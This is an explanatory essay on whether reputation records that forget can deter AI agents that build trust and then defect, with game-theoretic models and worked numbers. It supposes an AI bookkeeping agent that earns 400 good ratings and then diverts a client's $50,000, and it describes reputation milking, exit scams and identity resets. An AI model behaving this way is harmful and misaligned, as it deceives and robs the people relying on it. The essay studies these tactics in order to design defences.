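# Can forgetting in trust records defend against AI systems that behave well and then defect?

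## What is a trust record that forgets, and what is it meant to prevent?

A trust record is a stored history of an agent's conduct that others consult before relying on that agent. Online marketplaces keep such records on sellers, credit bureaus keep them on borrowers, and several projects now build them for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks and handle money with little supervision. Many of these records forget, meaning that old entries expire or count for less as new ones arrive. One reason designers give for forgetting is to protect against an agent that earns trust in order to betray it later.

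Suppose an AI agent takes bookkeeping jobs on an open marketplace. It completes 400 of them, each worth about $20, and every client leaves a good rating. A new client reads the ratings and gives the agent $50,000 to pay suppliers. The agent sends the money to an account its operator controls and never takes another job. All 400 ratings were accurate, and the client hired the agent because of them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal for how AI agents should hand work to one another, would let agents with a high reputation "operate with minimal intervention", while low-trust agents would work under transaction caps and mandatory oversight. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation in such markets as capital that an agent can either preserve for the income it attracts or liquidate all at once.

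### The trust game

Economists study this situation with the trust game. One party decides whether to rely on an agent, and the agent then honours or betrays the trust. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, use these payoffs for a buyer and a seller, before any platform fees:

| What happens | Relying party gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| No reliance | 0 | 0 |
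| Reliance, and the agent honours it | r | r |
| Reliance, and the agent betrays it | −1 | 1 |

The value r lies between 0 and 1, so both sides do better with an honoured deal than with no deal, but the agent gains even more by betraying the other party. Such a betrayal, which benefits the agent now and harms the party relying on it, is called a defection. Only the agent can exploit the other side in this game, and the relying party can always protect itself by refusing to deal. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, both players act at once and each can exploit the other. If the two meet only once and the agent cares only about its own payoff, the relying party's sensible choice is to refuse, which leaves both with 0 when each could have had r.

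Game theorists distinguish a commitment type, which always behaves well, from a strategic type, which behaves well only when doing so benefits it. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, defines an agent's reputation as the probability, p, that others assign to its being the commitment type. Suppose a client gains r from an honest job and loses 1 from a betrayal. If a strategic agent would defect on the job at hand, relying on an agent of unknown type yields p·r − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 1/(1 + r). With r = 0.5, p must exceed two-thirds. If the client would lose 9.5 from a betrayal instead of 1, and r stays at 0.5, p must exceed 95%. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly distinguishes reputation, which is an agent's public, verifiable history, from trust, which is a private threshold that each client sets for the task.

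A trust record matters because it changes p, but an honest job changes p only if a strategic agent might have defected on it. By Bayes' rule, one honest job raises p to p/(p + (1 − p)q), where q is the chance that a strategic agent would also have done the job honestly. If q is 1, p does not change. If none of the $20 bookkeeping jobs was worth cheating on, both types would have completed all 400 honestly, so the client with $50,000 has learned that the agent is competent but almost nothing about its type.

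### Windows and decay

Few clients read a whole trust record. Most look at a score that the platform computes from it, such as the share of jobs that went well. Some records forget nothing. For example, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace in which language models run the sellers and buyers. Each seller has a running total of its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings since trading began.

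Forgetting is any rule that deletes older entries or gives them less weight in the score. The simplest version is a window, which counts only the last K interactions. Uber's *How star ratings work* describes a driver's rating as the average of the last 500 ratings from riders (K = 500). A window can also cover a fixed period of time. Pei cites eBay's counts of the ratings a seller received in the last six months, and the Better Business Bureau's ranking of firms on their last 36 months. The other basic rule is decay, which steadily reduces the weight of each entry. Its half-life is the number of days or jobs it takes for the weight to halve.

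The table compares three records of an agent that has done 100 jobs and failed at two of them, job 20 and job 95. The first record forgets nothing, the second keeps only the last K = 20 jobs, and the third decays with a half-life of 20 jobs, so an entry that is *a* jobs old has the weight 2^(−*a*/20).

| After job 100 | Nothing forgotten | Window, K = 20 | Decay, half-life 20 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
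| Weight of the old failure (job 20) | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Weight of the recent failure (job 95) | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Total weight of all entries | 100 | 20 | 28.4 |
| Score | 98.0% | 95.0% | 96.8% |
| Score after 20 more honest jobs | 98.3% | 100% | 98.4% |

The recent failure lowers the score by three percentage points under decay and five under the window, but by only one in the full record, where more good entries dilute it. The window counts the failure in full for 20 jobs and then removes it, while decay reduces its weight from the start but never quite to zero.

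Most working systems correct for records with few entries, so that one good rating does not produce a perfect score. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that later designers have often borrowed. With g good and b bad entries, the expected chance of good conduct next time is (g + 1)/(g + b + 2). A newcomer starts at 0.5, and an agent with seven good entries and one bad one scores 0.8. To forget, the system multiplies each entry by a factor between 0 and 1 once for every later entry. The system forgets nothing if the factor is 1 and keeps only the latest rating if it is 0. The half-life of 20 jobs in the table corresponds to a factor of about 0.966.

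Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, apply the same idea to Cairn, a platform where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. Cairn's half-life is three days, very short by the standards of human marketplaces. The score also drifts back to a neutral 0.5 when no new ratings arrive. By Cairn's formula, 30 perfect ratings arriving together give a score of 0.93. With no further ratings, the score falls to 0.87 after three days and 0.50 after a month, the same as for an agent with no ratings.

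Records can also decay without lowering the score. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, shrinks the good and the bad evidence in the same proportion, so an inactive agent keeps its average score but has less evidence behind it. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the level of a reputation, meaning how good the ratings are, from its maturity, meaning how much history supports them. A client who looks only at the level would not notice this second kind of forgetting.

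### Three kinds of late defection

A late defection comes after a period of good conduct has raised trust in the agent. Computer scientists have several names for agents that do this. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, calls them "traitors". Chard and colleagues test their platform against "camouflage" agents, which answer correctly a set number of times and then always answer wrongly. These names cover at least three different plans.

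One threat is a last betrayal before exit, when an agent is about to leave the market or abandon its identity and later entries in its record no longer matter to it. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009), which tests cheating sellers in simulated marketplaces, calls this extremely difficult to combat because a departing seller can cheat as much as it likes without consequence. A seller can also stay in the market through an identity reset, dropping its damaged identity and starting again under a new one. One simulated seller traded honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15 while the complaints were still on their way, and then opened new accounts. Against one scoring system, it earned about 2.7 times the profit of an honest seller. Against the Beta system, it earned only 59% of an honest seller's profit, apparently because buyers had by then found sellers they could rely on and preferred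 them to newcomers.

An agent that intends to stay in a system can milk its reputation by cheating while its reputation is good, rebuilding it with honest work under the same name, and then cheating again. *TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005), a defence for peer-to-peer networks, describes a participant that could "oscillate between building and milking reputation". Such an agent needs its record to recover, so how long a bad entry lasts matters a great deal to it. If the record counts only the last 20 jobs, the agent could cheat on every 21st job and have a perfect score each time it cheats.

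In the remaining plan, an agent is honest on small jobs, where cheating would gain it little, and cheats on a large one. This works best when the score counts every transaction equally, whatever its value. In Kerr and Cohen's simulations of the Beta system, sellers that cheated at random half the time made 63% of an honest seller's profit, while sellers that cheated only on expensive goods made 126%. The second tactic made only 35% under a scheme that scaled gains and losses of trust to the value of each sale. Jøsang and Ismail describe a real attempt in which three men offered a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from praising each other and partly from earlier honest sales. The buyer grew suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through.

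An agent can combine these plans. The bookkeeping agent cheated on a large job as it exited, so it had no reason to care about the bad rating that followed. A seller that cheats on one expensive item a year and trades honestly in between is milking, and it does care about its rating because it plans to keep trading.

### Two meanings of "patient"

Economists measure patience with the discount factor, δ, which is how much an agent values the next round relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a dollar due in ten rounds is worth 35 cents today; at δ = 0.99, it is worth 90 cents. Pei also interprets δ as the chance that the game continues for another round, so an agent that will probably be gone soon counts as impatient. A patient agent is easier to deter because it values future income highly, and a defection on its record puts that income at risk. How much is at risk depends on how long the defection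 stays on the record.

In everyday speech, though, a patient agent is one that can wait. A waiting agent will behave well for as long as it takes to reach one large prize, and that patience doesn't make it easy to deter. A high δ can even make the wait more worthwhile. A prize 100 rounds away is worth 37 cents on the dollar at δ = 0.99 and less than a hundredth of a cent at δ = 0.9, so an agent that discounts heavily would not bother to wait. Whether a bad rating can deter the agent depends on what it wants after the prize. If the bookkeeping agent looks forward to years of fees, stealing $50,000 puts those fees at risk. If its plans end with the $50,000, it has no later income to lose from a bad rating, and a high δ only makes it more willing to do the 400 honest jobs first.

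### The hope and the worry

Designers have not always made records forget in order to deter agents like these. Jøsang and Ismail discount old feedback because an agent "may change its behaviour over time", which makes old ratings a poor guide to its current conduct. *Deliberative Curation* uses decay so that a stale reputation does not confer permanent authority. Srivatsa and colleagues compress older entries partly to save storage and speed up the calculation.

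The strategic argument for forgetting is that an agent may behave well at first so that it can cheat later. Hoffman and colleagues explain that a system that treats old good behaviour and new bad behaviour equally lets an attacker hide present misconduct behind its past. Suppose an agent completes 400 jobs honestly, then cheats on the next 20. A score that counts every job is still 95%, which many clients would accept, while a score that counts only the last 20 jobs is zero. The hope is that under the second rule an agent can never build up enough credit to cover a run of cheating, and has to keep behaving well to keep its score.

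The same rule also erases bad conduct. Srivatsa and colleagues warn that a record covering only a short period may drop a malicious participant's wrongdoing once that period has passed. If the agent with 20 betrayals finds clients for 20 more honest jobs, perhaps small ones at a low price, its window shows 100%, the same score the next client would see for an agent that has never cheated anyone.

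## Why does good behaviour break down when the end is in sight?

An agent on its last job has nothing to lose from a bad rating. In theory, this can destroy trust in every earlier job too.

### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten set out the problem in 1978 with a story about a chain store. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) presents a teaching version in which the chain has outlets in 20 markets. In each market in turn, a rival decides whether to enter. If it does, the chain either shares the market or fights a price war that costs both sides money. According to *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), Selten's intuition was that the chain would fight early rivals to frighten off later ones and would share only near the end.

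Backward induction, which means solving the last round first and then working back one round at a time, gives a different answer. In market 20 the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival enters because it can foresee this. A price war in market 19 could be profitable only if it changed what happens in market 20. It can't, so the chain shares market 19 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier market.

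The trust game unravels in the same way. Suppose everyone knows that an agent is strategic and will be offered exactly 20 jobs. It would defect on job 20, so the client refuses. Honest work on job 19 then couldn't help it get another job, so it would defect there too, and that client also refuses. The same reasoning applies back to job 1, so no client ever trusts the agent, although both sides would gain from 20 honoured deals. Milgrom and Roberts stress that past conduct makes no difference. Even if the chain had fought every previous rival, the next one would still expect it to share. Likewise, a client who had seen 19 honest jobs would still refuse the twentieth. In this model a trust record is useless with or without forgetting, because clients are already certain that the agent is strategic.

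The argument works only if there is a last round from which everyone can count back. Rasmusen contrasts a game that will stop at some unknown date before a fixed deadline with one that has a constant chance of stopping after each round. As the deadline approaches, the most time the first game could have left shrinks to zero, so trust still unravels. The second game looks the same after 100 rounds as it did at the start, so trust can survive, as it can in models of endless play. The length must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

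### A small chance of an honest type

Milgrom and Roberts found another way to avoid this breakdown, as did Kreps and Wilson (1982) in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. Both papers keep the known last round but make rivals unsure what kind of player the chain is. In Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals see a small chance that the chain profits from price wars. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, they see a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting, whatever the cost. In the trust game, this becomes a small chance that the agent is a commitment type. Past conduct now helps the client judge which type the agent is. One defection proves that the agent is strategic, while an honest job leaves the client unsure, so a strategic agent has a reason to imitate an honest one.

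Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that reputation can still matter when every rival knows the chain's true payoffs, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Similarly, an agent may still behave well when all its clients know its true payoffs, because each client thinks the agent is protecting its reputation with the others.

From here on, *q* no longer has its meaning from the Bayes' rule formula. It is now the probability of good conduct at which trust becomes worthwhile in a single round, which is 1/(1 + *r*), as in the previous section. As before, *p* is the agent's reputation. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, restated for the trust game, the client trusts the agent with *n* rounds left if *p* is above *q* to the power *n*. This threshold falls as *n* grows, so even a low reputation can be enough when many rounds remain.

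The rule comes from working backwards from the last round. In that round, a strategic agent defects, so the chance of good conduct is *p*, and the client trusts the agent if *p* is above *q*.

With two rounds left and p above *q*, a strategic agent does the job honestly, because the client will trust it again in the last round and it can defect then. If p is below *q*, the agent's choice is less obvious:

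- It can't be honest every time. An honest job would then teach the client nothing, p would stay below *q*, and the client would refuse the last job. The agent would have passed up a defection for no reward.
- It can't defect every time either. An honest job would then prove that the agent was the commitment type, and a strategic agent would do better to be honest now and cash in that proof in the last round.

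So the agent randomises, behaving honestly just often enough that one honest job raises its reputation to exactly *q*. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of an honest job is then *p*/*q*. The client trusts the agent if *p*/*q* is above *q*, that is, if *p* is above *q*².

With n rounds left, a strategic agent is certain to be honest if p is above *q* to the power n − 1, and it randomises if p is below that. Each further round multiplies this threshold by *q*, which is less than 1, so the threshold shrinks fast and a very small reputation is enough to keep the agent honest while many rounds remain.

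### A reputation of 1%

In one example, a client would lose as much from a betrayal as it would gain from an honest job, so *q* = 1/2. The agent earns 0.5 from an honest job and 1 from a betrayal, and clients think there is a 1% chance that it is the commitment type. That 1% is above (1/2)⁷, which is about 0.8%, but below (1/2)⁶, which is about 1.6%, so clients trust the agent while seven or more rounds remain. A strategic agent is certain to be honest while eight or more remain, which covers the first 93 rounds of a 100-round game and the first 993 of a 1,000-round game.

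The table covers the end of the game. The client's chance of trusting is for an agent that clients have trusted in every earlier round and that has never defected. The last column shows how many of 100 agents, one of them a commitment type, would still have a clean record after the round if clients trusted them every time.

| Rounds left | Reputation before the round | Chance that the client trusts | Chance that a strategic agent is honest | Clean records left, of 100 |
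|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 7 | 1% | 100% | 64% | 64 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 50% | 49% | 32 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 50% | 48% | 16 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 50% | 47% | 8 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 43% | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 33% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 |

Both types of agent are honest in all 93 safe rounds before the final phase, so an agent's reputation, p, stays at 1%. In the final phase, about half of the remaining agents defect in each round, so the survivors' reputation doubles each time. It is highest just before the last job, on which a strategic agent is certain to defect.

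From six rounds left onwards, the agent's reputation sits exactly at the threshold where clients are indifferent between trusting and refusing, and they trust half the time. This keeps a strategic agent willing to randomise between honesty and betrayal, because an honest job earns 0.5 now plus an even chance of earning 1 by betrayal in the next round, which equals the 1 it could get by betraying now. After a single refusal, clients never trust the agent again, because they learn nothing about it when they refuse and the threshold keeps rising. In the chain-store game, by contrast, a rival's entry forces the chain to show how it will respond.

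Samuelson (2012) notes in *Reputations* that the length of the final phase doesn't depend on the length of the game, so the safe phase takes up nearly all of a long game. The length of the final phase does depend on the client's exposure. The client in the previous section who would lose 9.5 from a betrayal and gain 0.5 from an honest job has *q* = 0.95. At a prior of 1%, that client trusts the agent only while 90 or more rounds remain, and never trusts an agent that will do fewer than 90 jobs in total. A higher prior shortens the final phase. At a prior of 10% and *q* = 1/2, clients trust until only three rounds remain.

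The agent must also care enough about later rounds. Kreps and Wilson show that a chain that discounts the future heavily gives in to the first rival. Similarly, with the payoffs in the table, a strategic agent with a discount factor below 0.5 defects the first time anyone trusts it.

### The right kind of doubt

Kreps and Wilson concede that their assumptions favour their result. In their model one lapse destroys a reputation completely, and they remark that a reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is. They also suspect that by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, "one can get out of a game-theoretic analysis whatever one wishes". A modeller cannot determine from game theory which doubt clients really have.

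The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on that choice. With a known last round, two strategic players defect in every round, by the same backward induction. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, add a small chance that one player can only play Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. They prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. Other kinds of doubt support cooperation less reliably. If the players are unsure only about what one of them earns in each round, both still defect in every round. If each thinks the other may enjoy mutual cooperation, cooperation becomes possible but not certain. The trust game needs doubt about only one side, because only the agent can exploit the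 other player.

The limit can also be large. Suppose mutual cooperation scores 1, mutual defection 0, a successful betrayal 1.5 and being betrayed −0.5. With a 1% chance of Tit-for-Tat, the proof guarantees that the strategic player will imitate Tit-for-Tat only while more than 502 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose, and actual cooperation may last much longer. But in a relationship of 400 rounds, a guarantee for "all but the last few rounds" may not cover any of them.

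Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, gives a more worrying example. A seller with a finite life can choose whether to put effort into making good products. If buyers think it might be a type whose products always work, it makes an effort in every period but the last, hoping to pass for that type. If buyers instead fear it might be a type whose products never work, one working product proves that it isn't, and it then has no reason to keep making an effort. Because buyers foresee this, it has no reason to make an effort in the first place. Clients of a new AI agent may well have this second kind of doubt. If they mainly wonder whether it is competent, a few good jobs settle the question, and a strategic agent then has no reason to stay honest.

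### When some rounds matter more than others

So far every job has been the same size. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an informant whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Accurate and valuable information builds credibility, so a hostile informant has good reason to tell the truth at first, and stays truthful until the stakes are high enough to make a lie worth losing that credibility.

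A large job can thus lead an agent to defect long before its last job. Suppose the agent from the table receives a job with 100 times the usual stakes, with 50 ordinary jobs still to follow. Defecting on the large job yields 100. Honest work on it yields 50, and the later jobs can add at most 25.5, even if clients trust the agent every time and it defects only on the last one. A strategic agent therefore defects on the large job, since honest work would bring it at most 75.5 in total.

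Later work finds the same pattern in other settings. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the literature as finding that early trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which then destroys trust. In their own model, a spy appears ignorant by waiting to use secret information, and the target grows less careful. Atakan et al. (2020) consider advisers and investors, and let either side choose the stakes. An investor who decides how much to save before taking advice controls how much a dishonest adviser could cost them. An adviser who controls which investments are on offer can choose when to exploit the investor's trust.

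### Tests with people

Economists have tested these predictions in the laboratory. In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had people play an eight-round trust game in which a lender decided whether to lend money, and a borrower who received a loan then repaid it or kept it. In each game, the experimenters set a small chance that the borrower would gain more by repaying. Otherwise, the borrower gained more by keeping the money.

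After many repetitions of the eight rounds, play roughly matched the theory, with borrowers repaying early and defaulting more often towards the end. But they repaid more often than the theory predicts, and kept repaying until later in the game. Camerer and Weigelt could account for this by assuming that lenders added a "homemade" 17% to the probability, set by the experiment, that a borrower would prefer to repay. In the example with *q* = 1/2, adding this belief raises the prior from 1% to 18%, which lets clients keep trusting until two rounds remain, instead of six.

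Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results with the same payoffs, but the theory failed when they changed what borrowers could earn. People responded systematically to the change, but not in the predicted direction. A homemade belief could not explain their response, and Ochs and Neral's data implied a different size for that belief.

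Part of the trouble may be that the prediction is odd. Few people would guess that clients should trust an agent less when it has more to gain from honesty. But in the final phase, clients must trust just often enough to keep a strategic agent indifferent. If the payoff from honest work for the agent in the table were 0.8 instead of 0.5, clients would have to trust it only 20% of the time instead of 50%, while the agent's own behaviour would not change.

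The prisoner's dilemma version has held up better in experiments. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. Together the experiments support the broad pattern of good conduct early and betrayal late, but they give much less support for predictions of the exact round in which trust should stop or of how people will respond when the payoffs change.

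### What forgetting can change in the last round

On its last job, an agent compares what it gains from honest work with what it gains from defecting. No later client will read the record of that job, so the comparison is the same whether the platform keeps it forever, drops it after 20 jobs or lets it decay over three days. Forgetting can only affect how much clients trust the agent by then.

That effect can be large for clients who take scores at face value. The bookkeeping agent in the earlier example has 400 good ratings, and such a client would read its Beta score as the chance that it will behave well. With the full record, the score is 401/402, and the client would risk $50,000 on a job from which it expected to gain only $125. With a window of 20 jobs, the score is 21/22, and the client would need to expect a gain of about $2,400 to take the same risk. The agent is just as willing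 to steal the money under the window, but fewer clients would trust it with that much.

Forgetting would not protect clients in this way if they reason as Kreps and Wilson assume. They already ignore the honest jobs that both types of agent would have done, so dropping those entries doesn't change what they are willing to risk, but dropping a defection does. If the agent cheated someone 25 jobs before the end, clients with the full record would refuse the last job, but clients who see only the previous 20 jobs might hand over the money.

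## How long must a defection stay on the record to deter it?

If an agent plans to stay in the market and there is no known last round, a simple inequality shows how long a bad rating must last to make cheating unprofitable.

### The basic inequality

Suppose an agent earns *r* in every round in which clients trust it. If it defects, it earns an extra G in that round, and clients then refuse to deal with it for K rounds. After that the record has forgotten the defection and clients trust the agent again. Discounted at δ per round, the income it loses comes to

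r(δ + δ² + … + δ^K) = r·δ(1 − δ^K)/(1 − δ).

If this loss is greater than G, the agent does better to stay honest. An agent that milks the system by defecting whenever its record is clean earns *r* + G once every K + 1 rounds and nothing in between, which beats steady honesty exactly when G is greater than this loss. So an agent that gains by cheating once also gains by cheating again each time the record clears.

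Take *r* = 1 and G = 20, so that one defection brings in as much as 20 honest jobs, and let δ = 0.99. If clients shut the agent out for 22 rounds, it loses 19.6, which is less than it gains by defecting. One more round raises the loss to 20.4, which is enough to deter it. If clients shut it out permanently, it would lose 99, almost five times what is needed. With these values, a record that erases the defection after 23 rounds deters the agent as well as one that keeps it forever.

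However, 23 rounds is only just enough when every betrayed client leaves a rating. If only half do, the defector's expected loss halves, and the defection has to stay on the record for 52 rounds.

### A ceiling on the penalty

The table gives the loss from a defection for different windows and discount factors, again with *r* = 1.

| Rounds of exclusion (K) | Loss at δ = 0.9 | Loss at δ = 0.99 | Loss as δ approaches 1 |
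|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 7.9 | 18.0 | 20 |
| 23 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 23 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 39.1 | 50 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 62.8 | 100 |
| Permanent | 9.0 | 99 | no limit |

An agent with δ = 0.9 discounts future rounds so heavily that it loses only 9 from permanent exclusion, so no trust record, however long, will deter it from defecting to take 20.

For a very patient agent, the loss approaches K·*r*, because the agent values each lost round almost in full but loses only K of them. A window of 20 rounds or fewer therefore deters no agent from a gain of 20, since the loss stays below 20 for any δ below 1. A window of 21 rounds deters only agents with a δ above about 0.9955. Under permanent exclusion, the loss grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so a patient enough agent would give up a gain of any size to keep its place in the market.

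Forgetting thus limits the penalty for defecting, and the designer has to set that limit without knowing how much an agent could gain by defecting. K has to exceed G/*r* for the largest gain an agent might come across. For the bookkeeping agent that stole $50,000, even if its whole $20 fee were profit, a window of 20 jobs could cost it at most $400, and a window of 500 jobs, like Uber's, at most $10,000. The window would have to cover more than 2,500 jobs to make the theft unprofitable, and even then only for an agent that planned to keep working.

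Decay also limits the total penalty, even though an entry never quite disappears. Suppose clients withdraw business in proportion to the entry's weight, so the agent loses all of its business just after a defection and half once the weight has halved. With a half-life of 20 jobs, the agent's total loss can never exceed about 29 rounds of income. At δ = 0.99 the loss is 22.6 rounds, just enough to deter a gain of 20. The shortest half-life that would deter that gain is a little over 17 jobs.

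### Will clients keep refusing?

The inequality assumes that clients refuse the agent for all K rounds, but they may have no reason to. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, study a large society in which people meet at random and records keep past defaults for a limited time. They find that it is profitable to trust a defaulter whose record is about to clear.

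An agent one round away from a clean record has nearly as much to lose as an agent that already has one. If it honours the next job, its record is clean, and if it defects, it faces the full exclusion again. A client who can see the date of the old defection can therefore safely trust the agent, and some client will, which shortens the exclusion from K rounds to K − 1. The same reasoning then applies to an agent two rounds away, and so on until no exclusion is left. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that when clients see the exact record within the window, trust cannot last in any equilibrium that is robust to small random differences in what people gain.

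Their remedy is to show clients only whether an agent has defaulted within the window, not when. Clients then can't tell an agent whose default is about to drop off the record from one that has just defaulted. The recent defaulter is dangerous, because another default would lengthen its exclusion by only a round or so. So clients have good reason to refuse both, and the exclusion lasts the whole window. A platform that wants a K-round window to keep defaulters excluded for all K rounds may therefore have to hide the dates of the entries in it.

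### When clients look at an average

Many marketplaces show buyers an average rating, and one bad rating seldom shuts a seller out. In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari (2010) analyse a platform that displays the mean of a seller's ratings over a fixed number of past transactions. A seller can get a higher payment now by misleading a buyer, but this lowers its average and its later payments. Aperjis and Johari look for the window length that makes truthfulness the seller's best policy over the widest range of circumstances. They find that longer windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful but high-quality sellers less truthful.

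A longer window keeps a bad rating in the average for longer but also dilutes it more. Suppose payments are proportional to the average. In a window of K sales, one bad rating then costs the seller 1/K of its income on each of the next K sales, which adds up to at most one sale's income, whatever K is. Discounting future income reduces this loss, especially when the window is long and the seller is impatient. For a patient seller (δ = 0.99), the loss is 0.90 of a sale's income with a window of 20 and 0.63 with a window of 100. For an impatient seller (δ = 0.9), it falls from 0.40 to 0.09.

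Proportional payments are also a very weak deterrent. The whole penalty is worth less than one job at any window length, so it can't deter a defection that gains the equivalent of 20 jobs. A longer window adds to the penalty only if clients react strongly to a small drop in the score.

A cut-off is one such reaction, and a simple example, separate from Aperjis and Johari's model, shows how it can affect good and mediocre sellers differently. Suppose clients hire only agents with at least 90% good ratings in the window:

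- A flawless agent that defects once drops to 89% in a window of nine jobs and loses its clients. In a window of 30 jobs it drops only to 97%, and it can fit three defections into every 30 jobs without losing anyone.
- A less able agent, whose honest work has already left three bad ratings among the last 30, is at exactly 90%. It has no room for a defection, and the longer the window, the longer one would keep it below the line. Whether that deters it depends on its patience.

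The long window lets the better agent build up enough good ratings to cheat sometimes and still meet the cut-off. Clients could raise the cut-off to 100%, but they would then turn away honest agents that had bad luck even once.

The same trade-off applies to decay. *Designing aggregation mechanisms for reputation systems in online marketplaces*, a short survey of this research, extends the result to scores that give more weight to recent ratings. Slower decay, like a longer window, takes in more of the past and has the same mixed effect on patient and high-quality sellers.

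### Why one rating can be as good as a hundred

Dellarocas's *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (2005) seems to contradict all this. It found that the highest efficiency a market can achieve does not depend on how many past ratings a seller's profile summarises. An earlier working paper, *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (2003), gives the full model and the proof.

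In the model, one long-lived seller auctions an item in each round to buyers who stay for only that round. After the winner pays, the seller either spends money on good service or cheats and saves the cost. Good service occasionally goes wrong and cheating occasionally goes unnoticed, so a bad rating is strong evidence of cheating but not proof. The platform stores N ratings and publishes how many are bad. Each new rating replaces a stored one at random, so the seller can't exploit knowing which rating will expire next.

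In the best equilibrium, a seller with no bad ratings always gives good service. With each bad rating it becomes more likely to cheat, and buyers, who expect this, bid less. The lower bids are the penalty. Suppose the item is worth $20 to buyers, good service costs the seller $10, a bad result follows good service 1% of the time and cheating 99% of the time, and δ = 0.999. Dellarocas's formulas then give these figures:

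| | N = 1 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Price with no bad ratings | $19.80 | $19.80 |
| Price with one bad rating | $9.59 | $19.45 |
| Average number of sales for which a bad rating lasts | 1 | 30 |
| Total cost of a bad rating to the seller | $10.21 | $10.21 |

To deter cheating, a bad rating must cost the seller at least $10.21 in total through lower prices. Cheating saves $10 and raises the chance of a bad rating by 98 percentage points, and the price cut comes one round later. A longer record only spreads the same total cost over more sales.

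A longer record also cannot reduce the harm to honest sellers. They get an undeserved bad rating on 1% of sales, and each such rating costs them $10.21, or about ten cents per sale on average. Dellarocas proves that even publishing the seller's entire history would not lower this average cost.

This is compatible with the ceiling on the penalty because the seller in Dellarocas's model gains little by cheating. Cheating saves the seller the cost of one job, which is always less than what the item is worth to the buyer. A single round of low bids can therefore outweigh the saving, though it could not outweigh a theft worth 20 sales.

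Even so, the price cut can penalize the seller by more than a round's profit, which exclusion could not. Excluding the seller for one round would cost it $9.80 in profit, less than the $10 it saves by cheating. With N = 1, the seller can keep trading after a bad rating, but only at $9.59, and it has to spend $10 on good service to restore its rating, so it works at a loss. Where clients can make an agent do this, the maximum penalty per round is roughly the price of a job, which can be far more than the profit on it.

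Longer records do slightly worse in this model when sellers are less patient. Honesty is worth protecting only if buyers value the item at sufficiently more than the cost of good service. At δ = 0.99, the required ratio of value to cost rises from 1.05 with one rating to 1.36 with 30 and 2.09 with 100. The disadvantage of longer records is much larger if sellers can switch identities for free. Dellarocas's solution is to start every newcomer with the worst possible record, so that nobody gains by switching. In the example above, that costs a new seller $10.21 with N = 1 and $306 with N = 30, so the single rating is strictly better.

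The result depends on strong assumptions. Buyers must already know the seller's costs and abilities, so they don't need old ratings to learn what kind of seller they face. Dellarocas leaves open the case where they don't know the seller's type. Buyers must also rate truthfully. If half of those who receive a bad item leave no rating, and the platform counts a missing rating as good, the required ratio doubles, and the $20 item no longer qualifies even with N = 1. The figures also describe only the best of several equilibria. In another, the seller always cheats and buyers always expect it. With N = 1, the best equilibrium requires buyers to halve their bids after a single complaint and restore them in full after the next good rating, and real buyers may not react so sharply.

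### Counting jobs or counting days

A window can cover a set number of interactions, as Uber's does, or a set number of days, as eBay's six-month totals do. Dellarocas treats eBay's window as a set number of sales, roughly what a seller makes in six months. This is reasonable for a seller that trades steadily, but not for one that stops trading after it cheats.

If the window counts jobs, an agent must complete K new jobs to clear a defection from its record. If every client refuses to hire it, the defection stays on the record and the exclusion is permanent. In practice the agent will probably have to cut its price until a client takes the risk. Suppose that leaves it half its usual profit on each job. It then loses only half as much per round as an excluded agent, so deterring the gain of 20 takes a window of 52 jobs instead of 23. The agent has to do all 52 jobs honestly, because another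 defection would restart the count.

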